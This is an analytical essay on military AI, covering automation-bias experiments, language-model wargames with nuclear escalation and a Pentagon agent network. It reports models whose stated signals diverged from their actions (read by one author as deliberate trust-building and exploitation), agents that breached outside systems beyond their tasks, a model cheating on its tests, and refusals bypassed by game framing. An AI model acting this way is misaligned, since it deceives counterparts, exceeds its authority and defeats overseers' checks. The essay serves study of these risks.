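Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily people defer to a machine. They asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft in pictures as friendly or hostile. After answering, some participants received a suggestion that the researchers attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system, with varying claims about the source's competence. They could then keep or change their answer.

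People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the machine's advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Reactions also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI, and how competent the adviser was said to be. If soldiers respond in the same way, a short introductory course could make them trust the software more than they should.

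But the participants were members of the public playing an identification game. Nobody would die if they were wrong, and no commander was waiting for more targets. Military training could make people more sceptical, or it could make them less sceptical, as it did with the Patriot crews. The experiment shows that deference varies with knowledge and circumstances, but its results can't be used to estimate how often an intelligence officer in his third week of 12-hour shifts would defer.

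Later work examines the decision to kill more directly. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) had people decide in a simulation whether to fire at targets that might be enemies or civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell substantially. The participants were again civilians. Lushenko (2023), in *AI and the Future of Warfare*, did survey officers at American war colleges, but asked about their attitudes towards AI weapons, which may differ from how they would act when given a recommendation. Hawley's work on Patriot is still more informative about how real crews behave than any of these studies, though it concerns a very different machine.

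### When approval becomes nominal

An officer's approval protects people only if the officer would sometimes refuse. If five reviewers each work ten hours a day and share 50 targets, they can spend an hour on each, which is enough to look at recent images and ask a colleague. With 500 targets a day, they have six minutes for each, enough to read a summary. With 5,000, they have 36 seconds and can do little more than confirm that the form is complete.

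Rejecting a target also becomes harder, because an officer needs a reason to reject it and the schedule leaves no time to find one, while the software has already supplied a reason to approve. Officers rarely learn of mistakes, so a long run of approvals seems like proof that the system works. One source told Yuval Abraham of +972 Magazine that officers often served only as a "rubber stamp", and the magazine reported that they treated Lavender's output as if it were a human decision.

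Adding more people to the chain helps less than one might expect. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders traditionally all help review an American target, but they tend to make the same mistake if they all work from the same outdated entry. Two Patriot batteries may have confirmed each other's false missile in 2003 for a similar reason. A lawyer can correctly conclude that a naval base is a lawful target without learning that the building is a school. An additional reviewer helps most by looking at something the others haven't seen, such as last week's satellite image.

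Armies could test whether the officers who review software-recommended targets are checking them. Airport security services project fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage to see whether screeners notice them. A headquarters could similarly insert files it knows to be wrong into its target list, with a safeguard to keep them from reaching a launch crew. If officers approved most of the planted files, their review would be adding very little to the software's recommendation, whereas rejecting nearly all of them would show that the review works, even if it is quick.

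## Language models as decision-makers in simulated wars

Lavender and Maven helped officers choose what to strike. A language model can also advise on whether a country should strike at all, and researchers test this advice in wargames, simulated conflicts where players make decisions for one side. Models in these games have often escalated, sometimes as far as using nuclear weapons. How often they escalate depends so much on the rules and on the wording and language of the prompt that no single rate can predict what a model would recommend in a real crisis.

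### Eight invented nations

In July 2023 Bloomberg reported that the US Department of Defense was testing five language models as planners in a simulated conflict. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites that test as a reason to study how models behave when they run a country. The researchers invented eight nations, loosely based on real ones, and had a single model play all eight in each simulation. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the training that makes models follow instructions and avoid harm.

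Each simulation ran for 14 turns, each representing a day. Every nation's model wrote private reasoning and then chose up to three actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade agreements to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. Another model summarised the consequences. One scenario began peacefully, one after an invasion and one after a cyberattack. The prompts described the actions as having real consequences and didn't mention a simulation.

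The researchers sorted the actions by severity and combined them into an escalation score. Such a score can hide the most important events. If a military exercise counted for 5 points and a nuclear strike for 50 (made-up values), ten exercises would score the same as one nuclear strike, so the nuclear choices need to be counted separately.

All five models escalated in some form, and most did so even in the peaceful scenario. They tended to build up arms against one another, and their escalations were often sudden and hard to predict. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons, and some justified violent actions as deterrence or as first strikes. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. The study shows that these models could escalate without provocation,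 but they are now several generations old, and each played only against copies of itself.

### A comparison with 214 experts

It's hard to say whether a model is unusually aggressive without human players for comparison. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 people with academic, military, intelligence or government backgrounds and put them in 48 teams to advise the US president in a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. The teams first set rules for using a new AI weapon, then planned a response after it misfired and killed members of a Chinese maritime militia. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game, with one model writing a whole team's discussion.

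GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon pick out targets.

The president had set three priorities, in order: protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group, and avoid escalating the crisis. When the researchers included these priorities in the prompt, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels, and the other two models became less likely to hold fire until attacked. A plausible reason is that the first two priorities are reasons to shoot early, while avoiding escalation came last. An instruction to avoid escalation may therefore do little good if it comes with goals that favour force.

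The simulated teams also lacked real disagreement. Lamparth and colleagues call the teams' discussions a "farcical harmony", and found no significant difference even when they described the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. A headquarters that used a model to imitate a debate among advisers would lose much of the benefit of a real debate.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, one with more warheads and the other with a larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

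On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a signal, which was a public statement of what it would do, and the action it actually took. Both sides moved at the same time and saw each other's signals and actions only afterwards, so Payne could measure how often a model did what it had announced.

The models chose from 30 actions, which Payne ranked from complete surrender (−95) to all-out nuclear war (1,000). They saw descriptions of the actions but not the numbers. The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a lead of 5 points won the game outright.

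The table shows how often each model reached each of four levels. Each percentage is out of 14 appearances, counting both sides of a model's game against itself.

| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or above) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Limited nuclear use (450 or above) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to destroy cities (850 or above) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
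| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The last row overstates how far GPT-5.2 chose to escalate. To imitate the confusion of war, Payne gave each nuclear-level action a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe. GPT-5.2 chose actions at 725 and 950, and accidents raised both to 1,000. Payne writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but Payne's detailed account shows that only Gemini did so deliberately, once.

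Payne reports nuclear use in 20 of 21 games, or 95%. The exception must be GPT-5.2's game against itself, which never went beyond signalling. But this count includes every action at 450 or above, and those at 850 and 950 are only threats. Payne mentions three cases in which a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If those were three separate games and neither side used one later, the share with actual nuclear use would still be 17 of 21, or 81%.

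Nuclear use rarely made an opponent back down. When a model acted at 450 or above and the game continued, the other side de-escalated in 4 of 28 cases. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. Accidents occurred in 18 games, and no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompts suggested considering it.

### Signals, actions and deception

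GPT-5.2 and Claude did roughly what they had announced about three-quarters of the time, and Gemini half the time. At low levels of the scale, 84% of Claude's actions matched its signals, but between 200 and 500 it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Payne interprets this as a deliberate strategy of building trust and then exploiting it.

The gaps are real, but the evidence that the models intended to mislead is weaker. In the passage Payne quotes as Claude's acknowledgment of the strategy, Claude explains why it went above the move it expected from its opponent, but doesn't mention any intent to mislead. His main example of GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation has a similar problem. After 18 turns of mostly restrained behavior, the model announced a nuclear campaign at 725 and chose exactly that. Gemini had expected a bluff and was surprised when GPT-5.2 followed through. An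 accident then turned the campaign into all-out war.

### The effect of a deadline

Nine of the games were open-ended and could run for up to 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, when the side with more territory would win. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of six with a deadline.

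GPT-5.2 reached 450 in one of its six appearances in open-ended games and in all eight of its appearances in games with a deadline. Two of the six open-ended appearances were the two sides of its game against itself. Without those two, it reached 450 in one of four open-ended appearances, and a difference this large from the deadline games would happen by chance only about 2% of the time if deadlines made no difference.

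The games with a deadline also had different stories from the games without one, and some of those stories came close to calling for a nuclear attack. In one, the models read that "Success requires decisive nuclear action", and in another that all options must be considered. The clearest evidence of the deadline's own effect comes from a race for mineral deposits, because that scenario's text doesn't mention nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 reached 450 in one of these games and 725 in the other, after reasoning in one that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Two games are a small sample, but they suggest that a deadline can push a model to use nuclear weapons even when the story doesn't recommend them.

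### How protecting a country can lead to a nuclear strike

Suppose a model's goal is for its country to hold more territory than its rival when a crisis ends. The country is behind on the last turn. Conceding gives it no chance of winning, a conventional attack gives it a 5% chance, and a nuclear strike gives it a 40% chance. If only winning counts, the nuclear strike is the best choice.

With 20 turns left, a conventional campaign might have a 35% chance of success because there is time to recover, while a nuclear strike might have only 25% because the enemy has time to retaliate. A model with the same goal would then have reason to show restraint. Its behavior can therefore change completely near a deadline even if its aims stay the same, and testing it only in open-ended crises would miss that change.

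The calculation leaves out the people the strike would kill. If winning is worth 100 points and the strike's harm counts for more than 35, the model should prefer the conventional attack, even though it will probably lose. Under Payne's rules, both sides lost military strength in a nuclear exchange, but civilian deaths had no score, a gap much like the one in the imaginary drone's scoring rule. The rules also gave no points for peace, and withdrawing could only lose territory, which makes the models' refusal to make concessions less puzzling.

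### Training text, wording or strategy

Strategic reasoning is only one possible explanation. A model may also be repeating patterns from its training text, which includes decades of Cold War writing about usable nuclear weapons, or following cues in the scenario's wording. Two later experiments help distinguish between these explanations because they change one thing at a time.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models decide whether to launch a nuclear strike in the last round of what the prompt calls an academic game. The model's country has nuclear weapons and its opponent has none. The model's leaders expect it to win, and launching guarantees victory with no retaliation. The prompt never mentions civilians or ethics. The country is losing badly in one version, tied in another, and going to win anyway in the third. Touchent ran each version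 30 times in each of four languages. For five of the models, the table gives the share of runs in which each launched, first in English and then in Japanese.

| Model | Losing badly | Tied | Winning anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% / 0% | 33% / 0% | 7% / 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
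| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |

The English results for Opus look strategic, since it launched only when it would otherwise lose. GPT-5.2 launched every time in English, even when it was certain to win without launching. The reasons given in its written reasoning were that a launch removed any remaining uncertainty and that the game attached no penalty to it. It had never deliberately chosen all-out war in Payne's games, where the enemy could strike back, so how restrained a model looks can depend on the rules of the game.

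The Japanese results favour the training-text explanation, because the strategic situation was identical in every language. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells more on the victims. Given an English prompt in a scenario it was already winning, Sonnet launched in 37% of runs when told to reason in Japanese and 93% when told to reason in English. Differences in translating the prompt can't explain that gap. But the instruction to reason in English by itself raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%, so an apparently harmless sentence can matter as much as the language. Changing the language also doesn't reliably make models cautious. Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in every run of the winning scenario in French, compared with 53% in English.

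*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by specialists. The researchers varied the country and some of the wording, asked each question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, while threats made up 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

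When only the country's name was changed, the models on average chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. This fits the training-text explanation, since the models were trained on different text about the two countries. It could also reflect strategy, because countries have different nuclear policies, and some answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

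Wording had a smaller effect in this study. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

Each explanation accounts for some of the results. The scenario defines what counts as winning, the model's training affects which considerations it raises, and its reasoning connects them to an action. The models' written reasons can't show how much each factor contributes, because a model can produce a convincing argument that did not cause its choice.

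### Why the rates differ so much

Payne reports nuclear use in 95% of games, while Jensen and colleagues find it in under 2% of answers. Part of the gap comes from counting games rather than individual answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 32 decisions across both sides. If a model used nuclear weapons in a random 2% of decisions, 48% of games that long would include nuclear use. Counted by decision, Payne's own rate is at most about 11%, since no more than 70 of roughly 650 actions were at 450 or above.

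The rest of the gap probably comes from the studies' designs. Payne's models fought a long contest against an opponent that also escalated, while Jensen and colleagues asked models separate questions and offered an option not to escalate. Neither design is obviously closer to a real crisis, which can last for days but can also end in a compromise that leaves both sides better off.

The answers were also unstable. In the escalation scenarios, the models gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the prompts. For 24% of them, a model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear choices. Payne's 21 games are too few to average out this variation, as he partly acknowledges, and the models he tested are out of date. OpenAI had moved from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol by June 2026. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which 12 models newer than those Rivera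 and colleagues tested also took catastrophic actions in simulations, including launching nuclear strikes against orders. In that study, better reasoning did not solve the problem. The risk has appeared in several generations of models, but its size in current ones is unknown.

### No real stakes and few human players

Wargames involve no real deaths, and a model may treat an obvious game as only a game. Payne suggests that fear helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that models may lack an equivalent. Touchent framed his experiment as a board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. Those refusals are a safeguard, but an officer who asks for help with an exercise could get around them in the same way.

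Models in a war game should be compared with people playing the same game under the same rules, because neither faces the real stakes that a president does in a crisis. The studies by Payne, by Touchent, and by Jensen and colleagues lack this comparison. People might also use nuclear weapons in a game that awards territory for escalation. Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with people, but their game had no nuclear options. Together, the experiments show that models can recommend nuclear use and that small changes affect how often they do it, but they can't show that models are more willing to use nuclear weapons than people are.

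No public evidence shows that any country has given a language model authority over nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The other two are Israel and North Korea. Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, which makes an experiment that puts models in the role of national leaders a poor guide to any current plan.

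### Advice under time pressure

A model could influence a nuclear decision without having launch authority. Leaders usually choose from a few options prepared by their staff, and a model could draft those options, summarise the intelligence or estimate how an enemy would respond. A leader who wouldn't otherwise have considered making a nuclear threat may take the idea seriously if it is one of the options listed. Rivera and colleagues warn that officials who come to rely on a model's advice might follow it with little thought, leaving the model effectively in charge.

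The United States already has a programme that uses AI to organise and analyse information for commanders across the armed forces, according to Fujimoto and Benz. One of its aims is to integrate nuclear command and communications. That could bring AI-processed information closer to the people who can launch nuclear weapons, though it doesn't give software the power to launch them.

Time pressure makes bad advice harder to notice. A staff with an hour can ask a model the same question five times and check whether the answers agree, but one with five minutes may ask only once. In tests by Jensen and colleagues, DeepSeek's model was the least consistent on escalation, mixing nuclear and non-nuclear answers on 42% of the prompts. A staff that asked only once would not see this inconsistency. A deadline could also affect the model's recommendation, if Payne's result for simulated leaders also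 holds for advisers.

A model's advice could also make leaders more careful, for example by pointing out that a warning might be false or suggesting a compromise that tired officials had missed. In the escalation scenarios, Gemini chose no escalation 58% of the time and nuclear use 1.9% of the time, both the highest rates of any model. A leader advised by a usually cautious model could therefore still receive a rare recommendation to use nuclear weapons.

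None of these experiments measured whether a model's advice changes what a human leader decides. In the simulation by Holbrook and colleagues, people often reversed a decision to shoot when a robot disagreed at random. This suggests that a model's advice could change a leader's decision, but the participants were civilians judging single targets. A better test would give expert teams the same nuclear crisis and a short deadline, and give half of them a model's advice. It would show how much the advice changes their decisions and provide the human comparison that the nuclear studies lack.

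## The Pentagon's planned network of AI agents, and how general systems differ from narrow ones

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a group of AI agents that will search military data around the clock and present commanders with options, including for targeting. In the wargames, researchers gave language models a written scenario and usually a fixed list of actions, whereas agents in this network would help to describe the situation and draw up the options.

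### What the Pentagon announced

The agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into "clearly presented options for commanders within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The Pentagon's AI office leads the project with the commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. Part of the technology comes from Palantir, which makes Maven, and Lumbra, a newer firm led by veterans and intelligence professionals. Cameron Stanley, who heads the AI office, called the project "an interoperable network of AI agents", meaning the agents can exchange information and tasks.

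Perez, a technology journalist, reports that officials want units to use shared agents instead of building their own. The first uses will be military decision-making and "predictive targeting", a term the announcement doesn't define. It could mean forecasting where a known missile launcher will be in an hour or forecasting who will become a fighter, which are very different tasks.

The Pentagon also didn't name the language models, say what the agents may do without human approval, or explain whether a commander can see the options they reject. It promised "rigorous testing" but didn't give a passing standard or a date. Air University reports that Hegseth has listed test and evaluation among the obstacles to faster AI and said "we are blowing up these barriers". In its January strategy, the Department of War gave each lead project, including the agent network, six months to produce a first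 demonstration.

That strategy extended the project to "kill chain execution", but in June the Pentagon said that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". Both descriptions could be accurate if agents did all the preparation and a commander made the final choice from targets the agents had picked out.

The military had already used agents in a war. Data scientists at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built about 33 tools inside Maven in the first two weeks of the Iran war, according to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026). One summarised the previous 24 hours for the commander in about 15 seconds, a job that used to take four or five people hours. About half the tools are still in use. These figures come from one official, who gave no error rate. Somebody will probably notice that a summary left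 out a delayed cargo flight when the cargo fails to arrive, but may not notice that a school is missing from a target file until after the strike.

### From an order to a list of options

The Pentagon hasn't published the network's design. Davidovic (2026), a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, describes the likely form of such a system in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*. A language model works out what the operator wants, plans the steps, uses databases, sensors and other software to carry them out, checks the results, and repeats until it has met the goal. Davidovic says it is unclear how far armed forces have got with such systems.

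Suppose a commander types, "Supply ships reach the port at dawn. Find the missile launchers that threaten them and give me options." The numbers in the table are invented.

| Step | What the agents do | What the commander doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the goal | Take "threaten" to mean within 150 km of the port, and "options" to mean ways of destroying launchers | A launcher 160 km away that is driving towards the coast, and the option of delaying the ships |
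| Set intermediate goals | Put finding launchers first and checking for civilians last, because dawn is close | The order of priorities |
| Choose what to look up | Open 200 of 3,000 recent reports, and send a drone to look again at a blurred shape | An analyst's note, in a system they didn't search, that a warehouse is now a shelter |
| Discard candidates | Keep 5 of 12 possible launchers, those with a confidence of at least 80% | Seven possible launchers, some of them perhaps real |
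| Discard plans | Draft nine plans and keep the three that score best | Six plans, and the scoring rule |

The commander receives a map with five launchers and three plans. Even a commander who studied the plans for an hour and rejected all of them would not learn about the shelter or the seventh-best plan. Asking the agents for their reasons helps only partly because, as in the wargames, the reasons they give may not be the real ones.

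A planning system has to filter the options it shows a commander, although Scale AI, a contractor that sells such systems, claims that they "deliver every option". In this example, the commander could leave each of the five launchers alone or attack it with one of four weapons at one of three times. That makes 13 choices per launcher and 13⁵, or 371,293, possible plans, which is too many for a commander to review. A human staff would also leave out nearly all of them, mostly because it would never think of them. The commander needs to know the rule the system uses to discard plans and be able to change it.

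Errors also build up over long chains of steps. If agents get each of ten steps right 95% of the time, they get all ten right only about 60% of the time. At 99% per step, they get all ten right about 90% of the time. Agents can recheck their work and catch some mistakes, but they may not catch a misreading of the original order, since every later check would rely on the same misreading.

Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, thinks language models have a more basic limit. A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, so it can't reliably solve a problem that needs more computation than its answer allows. He advises "extreme care" where accuracy matters, according to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026). Agents can partly avoid the limit by passing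 calculations to ordinary software, such as a standard program that can match 20 aircraft to 20 targets almost instantly. But the model still has to specify the problem correctly, and it could set the program to minimise fuel use when the commander cared about civilian risk.

### Davidovic's objection to agents in lethal decisions

Davidovic argues that some of these agents, particularly those that combine battlefield data or manage a battle, are unsuitable for lethal decisions because the features that make them useful also displace human judgement. She names initiative, interpretation, the ability to set sub-goals, and a memory that changes with experience. The invented order shows the first three. As an example of the fourth, an agent might rate a quiet area as dangerous because its memory includes a similar radar pattern that once came before an ambush. Someone who sees it treat two apparently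 identical situations differently can't easily tell whether it had more information or made a mistake.

Her minimum standard is that human judgement should be an important part of the explanation for why a force struck one target and not another. She compares the commander to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer withheld the man's alibi. The prosecutor signed the charges, but the officer's omission is the main explanation for the error. By the same reasoning, a commander's approval isn't enough if agents chose the evidence.

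Davidovic thinks the judgement people exercise when they design and test the agents is too far removed from the strike, because the agents may revise their plans many times in between. She also doubts that people could supervise agents in real time. The agents process so much data that supervisors would need another AI system to interpret it, which would raise the same problem.

Supporters of planning agents expect them to improve human judgement. An essay from Harvard's Belfer Center suggests that an agent in a planning team could reduce groupthink, bias and attempts to win favour, and find approaches that planners had missed. That is plausible where officers drop an idea because their general dislikes it, although the simulated advisers in the Taiwan wargame hardly disagreed. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, calls the Pentagon's access to frontier AI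 "a necessity" in the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. She was talking about access in general, and people can support that without wanting agents to filter targets.

A stronger objection to Davidovic is that commanders have always relied on other people to filter information. The police officer in her own example does this too. Courts can question and punish him, which they can't do to an agent, but an agent's log of what it opened and discarded may be more complete than an officer's memory. Designers could also reduce the problem by having the network show the commander how it interprets "threaten" before it searches, and list what it rejected afterwards. The process might then take minutes instead of seconds, an acceptable delay for many decisions.

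Her argument is therefore convincing against the claim that a final human signature is enough, but less convincing as a case against every possible design. She also doesn't compare error rates. If human staffs put ten civilian sites on a list of 1,000 targets and agents put on two, many people would prefer the agents. Nobody has published such figures, and they wouldn't settle the matter for people who want human judgement for reasons of responsibility or dignity as well as safety.

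Davidovic considers a ban unrealistic because armed forces and companies already use such agents. She wants tougher testing, limits on how far removed human judgement can be from the outcome, and safeguards that do not rely on a language model to interpret them. For example, a fixed rule could block any target within 500 metres of a listed school, though it would work only if the list were current.

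### Narrow and general systems compared

American military AI used to consist mainly of separate projects for jobs such as recognising images or controlling drones. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai describe a shift towards general models connected to operational data on classified networks. These general models fail in different ways from the earlier single-purpose systems.

| | Narrow system | General-purpose system |
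|---|---|---|
| Range of inputs | The formats its developers planned for, such as radar tracks | Almost any text, image or data, including plain-language orders |
| Full testing | Impossible, but testers can estimate an error rate for expected conditions | Impossible, and testers can't list all the tasks in advance |
| Predictability of failure | Mostly a few known kinds of error, such as a wrong label | Many kinds, often in fluent and plausible language |
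| Intermediate goals | Usually only those that developers build in | Can form new ones during a task |
| Shared faults | Affect every copy of one tool | Can affect every tool that uses the same model |
| Security | Decoys and jamming can mislead it | Misleading text can too, and it can infer secrets from ordinary files |
| Origin | Often military | Mostly civilian |

The main attraction of general systems is the range of inputs they can handle. Davidovic gives the example of a commander who says there may be a hostage in one of several trucks and asks which one. An older system could search for a hostage only if its developers had planned for that. A language-model agent could detect that three cameras had picked up a little blue, the colour of the hostage's clothes. But a blue tarpaulin could also mislead it, and testers are unlikely to have tried that exact case.

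Nobody can test either kind of system on every possible input, but testers can estimate a narrow system's error rate by sampling. If software labels 3,000 representative images without a mistake, they can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.1%. An agent that makes eight successive choices among ten options has 100 million possible paths, and 10,000 trials would cover at most 0.01% of them. Testers can sample an agent's tasks too, but they have to guess what commanders will ask for. Narrow systems lose this advantage when conditions change, as Patriot's testers and crews discovered.

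Shared faults matter more as more people use the same few models. CDO Magazine reports that, by the Pentagon's count, personnel deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil within five months. GenAI.mil is separate from Agent Network, but it shows how quickly agents can multiply. If 200,000 agents each did five tasks a day and their common model failed on one task in 1,000, they would produce 1,000 bad results a day. A second agent might miss these errors because it could have the same fault. According to Edwards, Stanley told an audience in September that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems. Separate systems are inconvenient, but people have a reason to investigate when two of them disagree. However, developers can repair a shared model once for everyone.

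Faults in the network may be hard to find. A Pentagon intelligence security official outside the Agent Network programme told Defense One that keeping track of every agent's performance was a major challenge and that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

General systems also create new secrets. In MeriTalk, Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom describes an AI system with access to maintenance schedules, supply data, readiness reports and deployment plans. When someone asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days, the system produces a list of weak points that none of the files contained. Ordinary access rules protect each file but may not cover the list. An enemy who knows that agents read intercepted messages can also write messages for them to find.

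The Pentagon has agreed to bring products from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, onto its classified networks, according to a Reuters report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Civilian customers use related models every day and find many faults that a small military programme would miss. But adversaries can also study the public versions, and civilian use provides little evidence of how a model handles deliberate deception in a war.

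### Where narrow systems are worse

A narrow system can be more dangerous than a general one because it is cheap. Recognition software fits on a $249 module in a drone, while the most capable general models usually run in data centres. The company that runs a general model can monitor its use, correct the model or cut off a customer. Nobody can do that with a recognition program that an army has copied onto thousands of drones.

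The number of targets chosen can matter more than how intelligent the system is. If 10,000 drones each choose one target and 2% choose wrongly, they attack 200 wrong targets. An agent that recommends 20 targets a day with the same error rate makes about one mistake every two and a half days, and a person might catch it. A simple recognition program can't use context that its developers left out. It may label an ambulance as a truck, while a general model could read the markings and a recent report about a nearby clinic.

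Cheap weapons can also spread quickly. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports that drone attacks by drug cartels in Mexico rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, with another 260 in the first half of 2023. The paper notes that armed groups have so far shared human skill, not AI. Software that finds targets would let the same groups use drones with fewer trained pilots.

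### Agents that went beyond their authorised scope in 2026

In 2026 AI agents breached systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and broke into Australian government computers without being told to attack, according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026). The Hugging Face breach happened during an evaluation of OpenAI's models. These agents reached organisations that had no part in their tasks, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating had affected only its own test results.

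The incidents show that capable agents can take serious unauthorised actions while working on something else, including during tests by their developers. They don't show that the agents were hostile or that a targeting agent would fire a weapon. Incident reports also don't include how many tasks agents completed without trouble. Armed forces can isolate their networks and limit what agents may do, and an agent that can only read files and draft text has few direct ways to cause harm. But the agents in the invented order also sent out a drone, and each permission of that kind gives them another way to exceed their orders.

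A presidential memo from June 2026 requires AI to be reliable, robust outside expected conditions, steerable to the commander's intent, and controllable, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The incidents are a reason to demand separate evidence that an agent can be controlled, because it can be very good at its task and still act outside it.

Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the Army's networks, is more cautious than the Pentagon's general policy. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, says a human is in the loop for all of its agents' work and that the command gives the agents more freedom as they prove reliable, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). He also says none of them "have strayed to this point", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*.

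That record is encouraging, but Eubank didn't say how many tasks it covers. Even 10,000 tasks without an incident would be compatible with a rate of up to about 300 incidents per million tasks. The record also comes from agents under tight restrictions, which Eubank plans to loosen gradually.

The same command wants agents for attacking enemy networks. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) revealed the plan, using documents the Army had sent to possible contractors. According to Help Net Security, the project's web page specifies that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight". No working version is publicly known. Agents' ability to get around obstacles alarmed governments and technology companies, but it is useful for such a weapon.

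Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company, worries that an agent might damage an American water utility while going through it to reach a target. William Marcellino of RAND compares the agents with 19-year-old marines, whom commanders trust with live ammunition partly because they know enough about the world to hold back. He says in Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* that public AI technology lacks this knowledge. The comparison slightly overstates the judgment of young marines, who also make terrible mistakes, but an agent could repeat a mistake on thousands of machines.

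### Could smaller wars lead to a loss of control?

Most research on AI and war concerns conflict between great powers. In their August 2026 paper, Kempkey and colleagues argue that civil wars, proxy wars and other smaller conflicts could also make a loss of control more likely or more harmful. They describe three ways this might happen.

War creates pressure to deploy AI quickly. A government that fears defeat may not wait for months of safety work, particularly if the work makes a system slower or less capable. But fear of defeat could also make commanders more careful, since a system that fails in battle can be worse than no system. The researchers expect the pressure to matter only if making a system safer actually reduces its performance.

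Long wars also wear down governments. A state that has lost many officers and officials may let AI take over intelligence or coordination, giving it access to sensitive data and the power to issue orders. A badly aligned system could then do more damage, and fewer people would be left to stop it. AI could instead strengthen a weak government by keeping better records and reducing corruption. The result depends largely on whether the AI helps human supervisors or replaces them.

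Failures are also hard to detect and stop in a conflict zone. Outsiders may not know that an AI system is misbehaving, and if they find damage, they may blame an enemy attack. Even if they identify the cause correctly, nobody may have the authority or safe access to shut the system down. Agents from different armies could also interact in ways that none of their makers had tested. Better satellite images and AI monitoring might make failures easier to see, but they wouldn't give anyone the authority or access to intervene.

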